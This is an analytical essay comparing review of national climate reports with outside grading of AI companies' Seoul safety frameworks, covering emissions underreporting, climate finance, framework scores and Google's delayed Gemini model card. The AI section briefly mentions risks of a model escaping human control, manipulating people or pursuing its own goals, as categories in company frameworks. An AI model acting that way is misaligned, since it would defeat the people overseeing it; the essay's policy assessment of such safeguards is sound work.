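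The process was slow even when it worked. In April 2010, Lithuania filed the inventory that led to its suspension. The experts completed their report in September 2011, and Lithuania regained its rights in October 2012, thirty months after filing. These dates are from UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2012). Such delays were common. In the 2012 round, the secretariat published only 16 of 43 inventory reviews within a year of the filing date, twice as many as in the previous round. UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013) attributes the delays to the experts' other work, a shortage of willing participants and a lack of money to send them.

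Some governments were also declaring more of their emissions data confidential, often citing national law. Experts who visited a country could usually see the figures under its own procedures. Teams that reviewed several countries from Bonn found the withheld figures very difficult to check unless the government sent them separately.

### Five rounds without a penalty

The biennial reports covered targets, policies, projections and support for developing countries. Expert teams reviewed each report and made recommendations, and other governments then questioned the reporting country in public. The teams could not adjust a country's figures, and no committee could suspend a country.

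UNFCCC's *Completeness and Transparency Assessment of Information Reported in Technical Review Reports* (2024) counts the recommendations made to 29 Parties over all five rounds. Reviewers made a completeness recommendation when mandatory information was missing, and a transparency recommendation when the information was there but too unclear to follow.

| Round | Completeness | Transparency | Total |
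|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 84 | 160 |
| 2 | 68 | 142 | 210 |
| 3 | 49 | 113 | 162 |
| 4 | 34 | 102 | 136 |
| 5 | 41 | 84 | 125 |

The average number of completeness recommendations per Party fell by 46 per cent, from 2.6 to 1.4. Transparency recommendations rose by 69 per cent in the second round, then fell back to their initial level.

The secretariat attributes the jump largely to a change among the reviewers, and experienced governments are unlikely to have suddenly become that much less clear. After the first round, the lead reviewers compared how teams had handled the same problems, including when to issue a recommendation and how to judge completeness and transparency. In March 2016 they agreed on common guidance for later teams, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions and recommendations* (2016). A passage that one team had accepted in 2014 could now receive a recommendation even if the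 government had written it the same way.

The counts therefore depend partly on the reviewers. The two 84s in the table probably hide an improvement, because the teams in the final round had more detailed guidance on what to look for. Comparing the second round with the fifth is fairer and shows a fall of 41 per cent, although the lead reviewers also planned further updates to the guidance. The fall in completeness recommendations is easier to trust. It began in the round when the guidance arrived, and reviewers need less judgement to tell whether a required item is missing than whether a passage is clear.

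The number of findings depends on the review method, as an automated check shows even more plainly. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025) reports that in 2025 the secretariat's simplified review produced 7,712 findings on 41 national inventories, many of them only changed notation keys that someone needed to look at.

The sample is also limited to Parties whose fifth review was already public in early 2024. The secretariat names 28 of the 29, and Australia, Canada, Japan and Russia are not among them. There is no comparison group of countries that reported without review, so some of the improvement may come from practice. A government filling in the same tables for the fifth time ought to leave fewer gaps even if nobody has corrected the earlier ones.

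### The questions governments kept leaving open

Some faults came back in almost every round. The secretariat lists three:

- Governments did not estimate how much each climate policy had reduced emissions, or explain why they could not.
- They did not make clear how far they would use credits from carbon markets to meet their targets.
- They did not show how much forests and other land, together with those credits, contributed each year towards the target for 2020.

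In the fifth round, reviewers made 15 recommendations about missing or unclear estimates of policy effects, more than they made about any other requirement. They made another nine about poor descriptions of the policies themselves. Together these made up 19 per cent of the total.

These estimates are harder to supply than a missing table. To estimate how much a fuel tax cut emissions, a government has to model how much people would have driven without it, then separate the tax's effect from those of fuel prices, better engines and other policies. The European Union was still citing this difficulty in its first Paris review, after ten years of recommendations.

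The recurring gaps about credits and forests may sometimes be deliberate. These items determine how much of a target a country must meet by cutting its own emissions, and a government may prefer to leave that undecided. The counts can't show how often that was the motive.

Reporting also became less complete in some areas. Recommendations about missing projections fell to eight in the fourth round, then doubled to 16 in the fifth. Several concerned fuel for international ships and aircraft, which governments should have projected separately.

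### Which faults governments repaired

Kyoto's clearest successes were repairs to national systems. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania all convinced the enforcement branch that they had made these repairs, most of them within a year of suspension. Governments could order each repair, such as signing a contract, hiring staff or setting up an archive, and reviewers could then check it in person. The biennial reviews had no power comparable to the enforcement branch's, and they were most successful when the missing information was something a government already had or could easily collect.

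Neither system dealt quickly with overdue reports. In October 2008 Luxembourg's national communication, a broad report on its climate policies, was almost three years late. The Compliance Committee noted this with increasing concern, but its enforcement branch had no authority over that type of report. Turkey filed its first biennial report in January 2016, two years late and together with its second. Fifteen of 44 industrialised countries missed the deadline for the second biennial report.

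Kyoto review teams could go further and replace numbers they judged wrong with their own estimates. Greece's emissions limit fell as a result, even though Greece never agreed that its figures were wrong. In the biennial system, a country could receive the same recommendation in every round and still leave the same gap in its next report.

In April 2024, Ruta Bubniene, who led the secretariat's work on these reviews, gave a favourable account of them in *Report back and wrap-up of NC/BR LRs' work*, quoting a British minister who said that expert review "holds us to account for delivery". But the counts only measure whether governments explained their progress, and a country could answer every recommendation while its emissions rose.

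A penalty might have made governments take the recurring faults more seriously, especially the vague statements about credits. It would have done less to improve the estimates of policy effects, because a suspended government could have ended its suspension by entering a number for every policy, and reviewers would have had few ways to tell a careful estimate from a guess.

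## Errors in climate reports that outsiders found

Climate reviewers rarely have the independent evidence needed to show that a figure is false. Between 2011 and 2026, scientists measuring the air and journalists reading government filings found large faults that official review had not revealed. Some figures were wrong, and others were correct under rules so loose that the figures gave readers very little information.

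### An Italian factory and a Swiss mountain

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a coolant that is also a raw material for Teflon. One tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. Almost all of it comes from HCFC-22 factories, and western Europe had only six in 2008, so scientists knew which sites to check.

One of the six was in Italy, west of Milan. Italy's inventory had shown hardly any HFC-23 emissions since 1996, but instruments run by Empa, a Swiss federal research institute, kept recording sudden peaks of the gas on the Jungfraujoch, a mountain pass 3,580 metres above sea level. In *Evidence for under-reported western European emissions of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23*, Keller, Brunner and colleagues (2011) combined two years of these measurements with others from the Irish coast. They used a model of air movements to trace the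 polluted air to its source and estimate how much HFC-23 each country had released.

Empa estimated Italy's emissions at 26 to 56 tonnes a year, while the national inventory gave 2.6 tonnes. For western Europe as a whole, Empa's estimate was 60 to 140 per cent higher than the emissions governments had reported. According to Hagmann (2011), in *Sketchy emission reports revealed by Empa measurements at Jungfraujoch*, Britain and the Netherlands had also reported too little, while the French and German figures agreed with the measurements. The model located all six factories accurately, which is a good reason to trust it.

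Hagmann puts Italy's unreported HFC-23 emissions at 270,000 to 630,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Destroying that much would cost only about €46,000 to €107,000 a year, based on an estimate of €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that ChemistryViews quotes from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group. Solvay, the plant's owner, said that it was investigating the discrepancy and that the plant already had an incinerator for HFC-23. If the incinerator ran less often than was assumed in the inventory, that could explain the gap, but Solvay's statement didn't settle whether it did.

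Kyoto reviewers could replace a country's figure, as they did with Greece's, but only if they had reason to doubt it. A near-zero figure probably looks reasonable for a factory that burns its waste gas. Hagmann points out that the Protocol provided no independent control, so the official verdict on a country depended on its own reports.

### Flights over Australian coal mines

Coal seams contain methane, which escapes when miners dig up the coal. Coal mining accounts for about a fifth of the methane that Australia reports. The Climate Change Authority (2026), an official Australian body, chose to focus on methane from fossil fuels partly because it comes from relatively few places. Having few sources also makes this methane easier to check.

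For *Evaluation of coal mine methane inventory methods using aircraft-based approaches*, Harris, Krautwurst and colleagues (2026) sent two light aircraft over Queensland's Bowen Basin, Australia's largest coal-producing region, in September and October 2023. One aircraft flew back and forth across the wind, downwind of a mine, at heights of up to about 2,500 metres. The researchers multiplied the extra methane in this wall of air by the wind speed to calculate how much was leaving the mine each hour. The second aircraft measured methane in the air below it. Together they covered 17 of the basin's 47 mines.

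The mines' operators had estimated their emissions in different ways, depending on the type of mine.

| Type of mine | How the operator estimated its methane | Total from the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Underground | Measured the gas in the ventilation and drainage systems | Within 8 per cent of the reported total |
| Open-cut, Method 1 | Multiplied the coal mined by a factor for the whole state | 5.8 times the reported total |
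| Open-cut, Method 2 | Modelled the gas from samples of coal drilled at the mine | 2.5 times the reported total |

Method 1 assumes that each tonne of coal releases 1.1 kilograms of methane. A mine that digs up 10 million tonnes a year would report 11,000 tonnes of methane, equivalent to 308,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The aircraft measurements averaged 5.6 kilograms per tonne at open-cut mines, although individual mines varied widely. At that rate, the same mine would release 56,000 tonnes of methane, equivalent to almost 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

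Day-to-day variation in a mine's emissions is unlikely to explain the gap between the open-cut mines' reports and the aircraft measurements, even though the flights covered only a few afternoons. In the same weeks, the same aircraft's measurements came very close to the annual figures for underground mines. Chance variation should also have put some open-cut mines below their reported emissions, but none were. Other sources upwind, including cattle, typically contributed only 1 to 2 per cent of what the aircraft measured. The evidence against Method 2 is weaker because it rests on only five estimates. The average difference between these and the operators' figures was not statistically significant, although the combined total was far outside the measurement error.

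Total emissions measured by aircraft at the open-cut mines in the comparison were 3.6 times those reported, a difference of 37 tonnes of methane an hour. If that difference lasted all year, it would come to about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 2 per cent of Australia's net emissions in 2022. Harris and colleagues caution that coal basins with different geology may give different results.

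Researchers have found similar errors outside Australia. Estrada, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends*, used satellite measurements to check US methane emissions from 2019 to 2024. They started with a map of the official inventory, simulated how that methane would spread through the air, and adjusted the emissions until the simulation matched the measurements. They estimated that emissions were 34 per cent higher than in the inventory for all human activity and 64 per cent higher for oil and gas.

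The satellite result isn't wholly independent of the inventory, because the researchers used the official map to divide methane between oil wells and cattle where both share an area. Official figures can also be too high, and in California the measurements lowered the total by 7 per cent.

### What the reviewers in Canberra were checking

Eight experts reviewed Australia's first biennial transparency report in Canberra from 8 to 12 September 2025. The problem with open-cut mines was already public by then. Satellite studies had found discrepancies in the Bowen Basin in 2021. In March 2025, the University of New South Wales announced that aircraft measurements at the Hail Creek mine pointed to emissions three to eight times the operator's figure (UNSW, 2025).

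The UNFCCC published the team's findings in April 2026. Only two concern the energy sector, which includes coal mines, and neither is about methane from mining. The team recommended that Australia state what share of its power station emissions comes from data reported by individual plants, and encouraged it to collect more detailed data on vehicles. The team also praised Australia's inventory system as robust.

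The reviewers read the inventory closely enough to notice that one part listed 170,750 tonnes of raw materials for glass and another listed 163,000. They traced the difference to a purity correction that the compilers had left out of one table. They also looked beyond the documents and found that Australia had stopped making carbon black in 2011, although its estimates for carbon black and some other chemicals assumed that factories had not changed since 2008.

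Reviewers check whether a report is consistent with the rules, with itself and with earlier reports. Checking whether it is true requires comparing it with the things it describes. There is a similar difference between testing an AI model and reading its developer's account of the tests. Australia's coal figures were consistent. The mine operators had used approved methods, the compilers had added up the results, and both kinds of open-cut method corresponded to the higher tiers of the IPCC's guidelines, which are supposed to be more accurate.

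South Africa's reviewers used outside data on fertiliser, so the team could have asked about Hail Creek, but it is less clear what they could have recommended. Accuracy is one of the framework's guiding principles, but the environmental group Bellona (2021) notes that UN rules do not require governments to compare their inventories with atmospheric or satellite measurements. Eight people with one week to review a whole country's emissions, policies and climate finance also have little time to weigh competing studies of a single coalfield.

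Automated checks miss the same kind of error. In comments published by the UNFCCC, Australia describes the secretariat's simplified review as an automated comparison of its 2024 and 2025 inventories. Such a comparison can't detect a factor that is too low in both years.

### A gap made mostly of forests

In November 2021, during the Glasgow climate summit, the Washington Post compared emissions figures for 196 countries with independent estimates. The national figures were 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes a year lower, according to Grist's *Report exposes the shaky data undermining the world's progress on climate change*. The upper figure is almost a quarter of humanity's annual emissions. Only 45 countries had reported emissions for 2019, so part of the gap depends on the newspaper's own projections for the other 151 (Common Dreams, 2021).

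At least 59 per cent of the gap, or about 5 billion tonnes at the low end of the range, came from how countries count emissions and removals from land. Much of the rest came from methane and fluorinated gases, the group that includes HFC-23.

Differing definitions can explain most of the land gap without any miscounting. Governments may count all the carbon that their managed forests absorb, including through extra growth caused by higher carbon dioxide levels in the air. Global models usually count only the direct effects of human activity, such as planting or felling trees. Suppose a country's forests absorb 100 million tonnes a year, 30 million due to replanting and 70 million to natural growth. The government would report 100 million tonnes and the model would give 30 million, and both would be correct under their own definitions. Bellona cites an earlier paper in Nature Climate Change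 that put the discrepancy between national reports and independent models at up to 5.5 billion tonnes.

Combining the two kinds of figure can make the world appear closer to its goal than it is. This can happen when a model's limit on global emissions leaves out natural forest growth but governments count that growth towards their targets. The Climate Policy Lab (2023) raised this kind of problem in a submission to the global stocktake, warning that inconsistent figures could leave governments with different ideas of how much they still have to cut.

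Definitions don't explain every discrepancy, though. Malaysia reported that its forests absorbed more than 243 million tonnes, which reduced its total emissions from about 333 million tonnes to 90 million. It assumed that these forests took up carbon four times as fast as similar forests in neighbouring Indonesia. At the Indonesian rate, they would have absorbed about 61 million tonnes, and Malaysia's net emissions would have been three times as high. The Central African Republic reported that its land absorbed 1.8 billion tonnes a year, enough to offset all of Russia's emissions, a claim the Post called improbable.

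Before the Paris system began, developing countries went through only the milder form of review, and many reported rarely. The UN's response to the Post was mainly about these weaknesses. A spokesperson blamed the gap on differences in reporting formats, in what countries covered and in when they reported. The UN also accepted that it needed to do more, including helping developing countries improve their data. The Paris system's common tables and two-year cycle address some of these problems, but the two definitions of a forest's contribution still differ.

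### Chocolate shops and a coal plant

Rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to climate change. In 2023, Reuters and Big Local News, a journalism programme at Stanford University, examined what governments had counted towards this promise. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo published their article as *Nations who pledged to fight climate change are sending money*.

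Governments had reported more than 40,000 contributions for 2015 to 2020, worth over $182 billion. The reporters reviewed about a tenth of the records and found at least $3 billion for coal power, airports, crime-fighting and other projects that did little or nothing about climate change. For more than $65 billion, the descriptions were too vague to tell what the money had paid for.

The largest sums came from Japan, which had lent Bangladesh at least $2.4 billion for a coal-fired power station at Matarbari. The plant was expected to emit 6.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but Japan counted the loan as climate finance because its development agency argued that a typical plant of that size would emit about 400,000 tonnes more. Italy counted a $4.7 million investment in a chain of chocolate and gelato shops in Asia. A spokesperson said the project had a climate component but would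 not say what it was.

None of these governments broke a rule, because the promise came with no official definition of climate finance. Expert teams reviewed rich countries' biennial reports in those years, but they had no common standard for rejecting a coal plant as climate finance. The UN secretariat told Reuters that it was up to the countries to decide whether to adopt a common standard.

Some officials have made serious arguments against a strict definition. Ghana's negotiator said his country would reject any definition that excluded natural gas, which it needs for economic growth. A Swiss official argued that poorer countries should be free to choose their own path. Small island states, however, want to exclude all fossil fuels. None of these positions justifies counting a gelato shop, and even a loose definition could require a government to explain how a project helps the climate.

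France had also reported three loans, worth $493 million in total, for a bank in China, a metro in Mexico and a port in Kenya. All three projects fell through and France paid out nothing. The entries accurately recorded what France had committed in a given year, but anyone who read them as money delivered would have overcounted by $493 million.

The Paris guidelines now require donors to describe their definitions and methods, and Australia's reviewers made a finding under that requirement, according to the UNFCCC. These descriptions help readers see how broad a donor's definition is, but the donor can keep using it. Eighteen months after the Reuters investigation, Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues (2024) reported in *COP29* that countries still had no consensus on what counts as climate finance.

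### Published figures, and what governments corrected

The climate reporting system has a good defence against the charge that it missed these faults, which is that outsiders could find them only because governments had published something to check. Empa needed Italy's published figure to compare with its own. The American satellite study used the official inventory as its starting point. Reuters built its database of 74 contributions from records that governments had filed with the UN, according to its *Search our database of questionable climate funding*.

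Published figures are more useful when they are detailed. The $65 billion in vague entries largely escaped scrutiny, while countries that described their projects properly were easier to criticise. Australia's reports to the UN give national totals for coal mining, which can't be checked with aircraft measurements over a single mine. Harris and colleagues could compare individual mines because Australian law requires large emitters to report separately and a national regulator publishes the results. Italy could have avoided the comparison altogether by marking its figure confidential, since it had only one producer, which is the usual reason for doing so.

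Publication has done less to make governments correct their figures. French and American officials told Reuters that they do not amend entries for cancelled projects and that no rule requires them to. It is unclear whether Italy revised its HFC-23 figures because of Empa's work. A newly compiled US inventory for 1990 to 2024 has the same underestimate of methane as the earlier official one, according to Estrada and colleagues.

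Australia has done the most, by changing its methods. In July 2025, it barred open-cut mines covered by its main industrial emissions law from using Method 1 if they produce more than 10 million tonnes of coal a year. It extended the ban to all open-cut mines under that law in July 2026. The government is also reviewing Method 2.

Ember's *Declining emissions in Australia's coal sector mask growing offset use* found that some large open-cut mines had reported lower emissions after changing method, without doing anything to release less gas. The lower figure may be accurate for a mine with little gas in its coal, but the aircraft measurements suggest that the reported total for open-cut mines should have gone up.

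### Bringing air measurements into the inventory

Some governments already use atmospheric data in their inventories, though often for minor purposes. Australia's inventory includes estimates of refrigerant gas emissions based on observations at its monitoring station at Cape Grim, Tasmania. Australia also uses the station's measurements to divide its refrigerant emissions among individual gases. The reviewers in Canberra asked how this affected the results, and Australia answered that it had no effect on the total. China told Canada that it considers atmospheric estimates too variable to rely on.

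The American researchers want to make the comparison routine. Their software is free to use, and they have adapted it for the U.S. Greenhouse Gas Center so that it can produce new estimates every year. This matters more now that the United States has suspended its reporting to the UN, because the satellite will continue to supply data regardless. The estimates would still be a poor substitute for an inventory, because the method covers only methane and can't separate the emissions of a small state such as Rhode Island from those of its neighbours.

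Under two of the approved methods, mine operators may use monthly, weekly or daily data to calculate their emissions, but they report only an annual figure. Harris and colleagues suggest that mines publish emissions for shorter periods, so that researchers can compare measurements from a flight with what the operator recorded at the time.

A simpler remedy is to require direct measurement. The underground mines' reports were accurate because the rules made operators measure the gas itself, which is easier in a ventilation shaft than across an open pit. The operators still filed the figures themselves, and nobody had systematically tested their accuracy until the aircraft flew over.

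## What AI companies published under the Seoul commitments, and how outsiders graded it

The only deadline in the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, seems to have had an effect. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with a framework. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to popularise such frameworks. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so at least seven companies published theirs in the first three months of that year. METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

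By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts all twenty by what they published. This was the position in December 2025:

| | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | |
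| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices. Samsung published a document titled as a safety framework, but it concerns AI that runs on the user's own device. METR left both companies off its main list but included Cohere, whose framework covers malware, discrimination and insecure code and sets aside the risk of a model acting autonomously. What counts as a framework for "severe risks" is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

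Any company that missed the deadline but appeared on METR's March list was only weeks late, except xAI, which had a draft in February 2025 and published the final version in August. At least two of the companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in June 2026.

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60 per cent) published frameworks, while about 88 per cent of Parties with a legal duty to file a climate report filed one. A framework is also easier to produce than a national emissions inventory, since a company can write one without collecting any data.

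### How firm the twelve frameworks are

According to METR, nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight describe conditions for halting development. The three without capability thresholds are from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. This doesn't necessarily violate the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds in other ways.

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It scores each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A score of 10 per cent on a criterion means the framework barely mentions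 the practice, and 50 per cent means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. Commitments worded as "we may consider" score lower than those worded as "we will".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear operators had decades to develop practices that AI companies are only starting to adopt.

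They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. For example, G42 scored 90 per cent for having a management committee on AI risk and 25 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while Anthropic scored 0 and 75 per cent. If these two criteria had equal weight, G42 would average 57.5 per cent and Anthropic 37.5 per cent, but a company with G42's committee and Anthropic's officer would average 82.5 per cent. Across all 65 criteria, this combined score is 54 per cent, three times the median. This is good evidence that most companies could promise more by copying existing provisions, though not that the promises would work equally well everywhere.

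Some practices are missing almost everywhere. No company scored above 10 per cent on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. Plans in case a model escapes human control had a median score of 6 per cent. Every company scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

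Promises of outside review can also be narrow. G42 committed to annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good enough. Climate reviewers work under a similar limit.

The study assesses companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. It also gives credit for having a threshold, even one that is too high, so a framework that was inadequate in this respect could still score well. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

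### Grading what companies did

The oldest set of AI commitments to receive a full scorecard predates Seoul. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, securing them and reporting on their limits, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described, and zero otherwise.

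Based on evidence up to 31 December 2024, the average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on this commitment.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the sixteen companies hardly develop models of their own. The climate tables use notation keys to tell such cases apart, but the companies had no equivalent. For this reason, Wang and colleagues sensibly recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part of it.

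The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the Seoul signatories nine days after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six organisations got an F. The group concluded that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. Only six of the sixteen had no published safety framework of the kind METR recognises, so at least four of the ten, including Meta and xAI, had published one that the group considered inadequate. It found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had done better, such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

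The broadest grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the results.

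Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every company got its lowest grade, or tied for its lowest, on existential safety. No company scored above a D+ in that category, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. Readers can't see how much the experts disagreed, because their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are prominent for their concern about advanced AI. This concern might make the grades harsh, but it doesn't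 obviously favour one company over another.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its customers decide how to use such a model and can build in the controls they need. Mistral also argued that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This concern about concentrated power is serious, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta also released open-weight models and wrote a framework.

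Five of the nine companies answered the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that participation showed the companies cared, since there had been little interest at first. But xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, skipped this one.

### Why the scorecards disagree

Two of these graders examined safety frameworks specifically, and they ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently. The table also includes grades from the previous index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

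| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios for how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and covers monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. They say other rankings differ because those also count things like safety research. That explanation works well for overall grades but less well for this table, since the institute's frameworks grade covers the same subject and uses indicators that SaferAI developed. The institute's experts could weight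 those indicators as they liked, so much of the disagreement probably comes from judgement. By July 2026 the disagreement had narrowed to a third of a grade.

The grades for companies without a framework are even harder to reconcile. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba had published one, but the institute's experts gave both a D- because Chinese regulation covers some of what a framework would. DeepSeek got an F even though it is subject to the same regulation.

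Standards can also change over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from July of that year, scored five frameworks on an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria for analysing risks. All five did worse when Stelling and colleagues scored the same part:

| Company | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 21% |
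| xAI | 31% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% |

Only Google DeepMind and xAI rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the other three companies probably lost points because the marking became stricter. At least one criterion did become stricter. It first covered whether a company had defined its tolerance for "most" risks, and later whether it had done so for all of them. New guidance for reviewers had a similar effect on the biennial climate reviews.

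Small changes in the index also call for caution. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between December and July, but its score only dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the boundary between the grades. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert in that time. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

OpenAI's results varied with what was being graded. It came first when graded on whether it had shown that it did certain things under the White House commitments. It got a third of the available marks when its framework was compared with nuclear safety practice. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), it was one of six companies that scored zero on disclosure of basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. These results are compatible, but a newspaper that quotes only one of them could badly mislead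 readers about the company.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

In spring 2025, Google was late in publishing the safety documentation for its best model. The delay shows that outsiders notice when a report is missing but can do little about it.

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, usually published a *system card* or *model card* with each new model, describing its abilities, limits and safety test results. Google published neither. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, observed that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety".

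Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested its latest AI model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming" (*Google's Latest AI Model Skips Key Safety Report*, 2025). A week later, Google had still not published the report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, described this as an apparent violation of promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits.

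The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported other experts' complaints that it left out important safety test results. A fuller document of 17 pages followed on 28 April, almost five weeks after people began using the model, according to Howays (2025), a website that summarised later reporting by TIME.

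Google's best defence is the policy in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which states that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that policy, a preview does not need a full report. But Google wrote the policy, and the public could use the preview from March, so any danger from the model began then, whatever the company called the release.

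A report that arrives five weeks late is better than none, and it may not count as late under the Seoul commitments, because their transparency clauses set no deadline.

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter and shared it with TIME in advance. Fortune also covered the accusation in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the parliamentarians asked the company to clarify what it had committed to on deployment and government testing, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations, in effect supplying the deadline that governments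 had left out at Seoul.

Google DeepMind replied that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with outside testers including Apollo Research. Howays adds that it shared the model only after the March release. Sharing it that late would still not clearly breach the Seoul promise about outsiders, because the promise includes the words "if at all".

Google's critics could tell that its model card was missing because competitors had published similar documents on the day they released their models. The critics could say that the card lacked detail, but its contents were harder to judge because they had no test results of their own to compare with Google's.

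### How companies rewrote their own rules

A company can also fall short by changing its framework. The Seoul text allows changes if the company explains them publicly, and unlike the Paris Agreement, it sets no expectation that each new version will go beyond the last.

Between its draft of February 2025 and its final version that August, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places. The draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The final version drops the commitment to outside testing and says that xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also drops the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues also note that Grok 4 had no model card at release, although xAI had promised to share its test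 results.

The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. Companies can have honest reasons to abandon a test, such as finding that it measures the wrong thing. Because xAI gave no clear justification, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a flawed test or weakening its commitment.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework are more mixed:

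| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Substantial acceleration over "historical rates" |
| The argument that a released model is safe | The company "will" update it | The company "may" update it if monitoring shows a need |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
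| Risk compared with competitors' models | Not mentioned | The company may take it into account when deciding on a release |

The first change matters because outsiders can dispute whether a rate has doubled, whereas the company can interpret "substantially" however it needs to. Version 3.0 also covers more risks than its predecessor, including models that manipulate people and models that pursue goals of their own. A reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to tell whether the new one is stronger or weaker overall.

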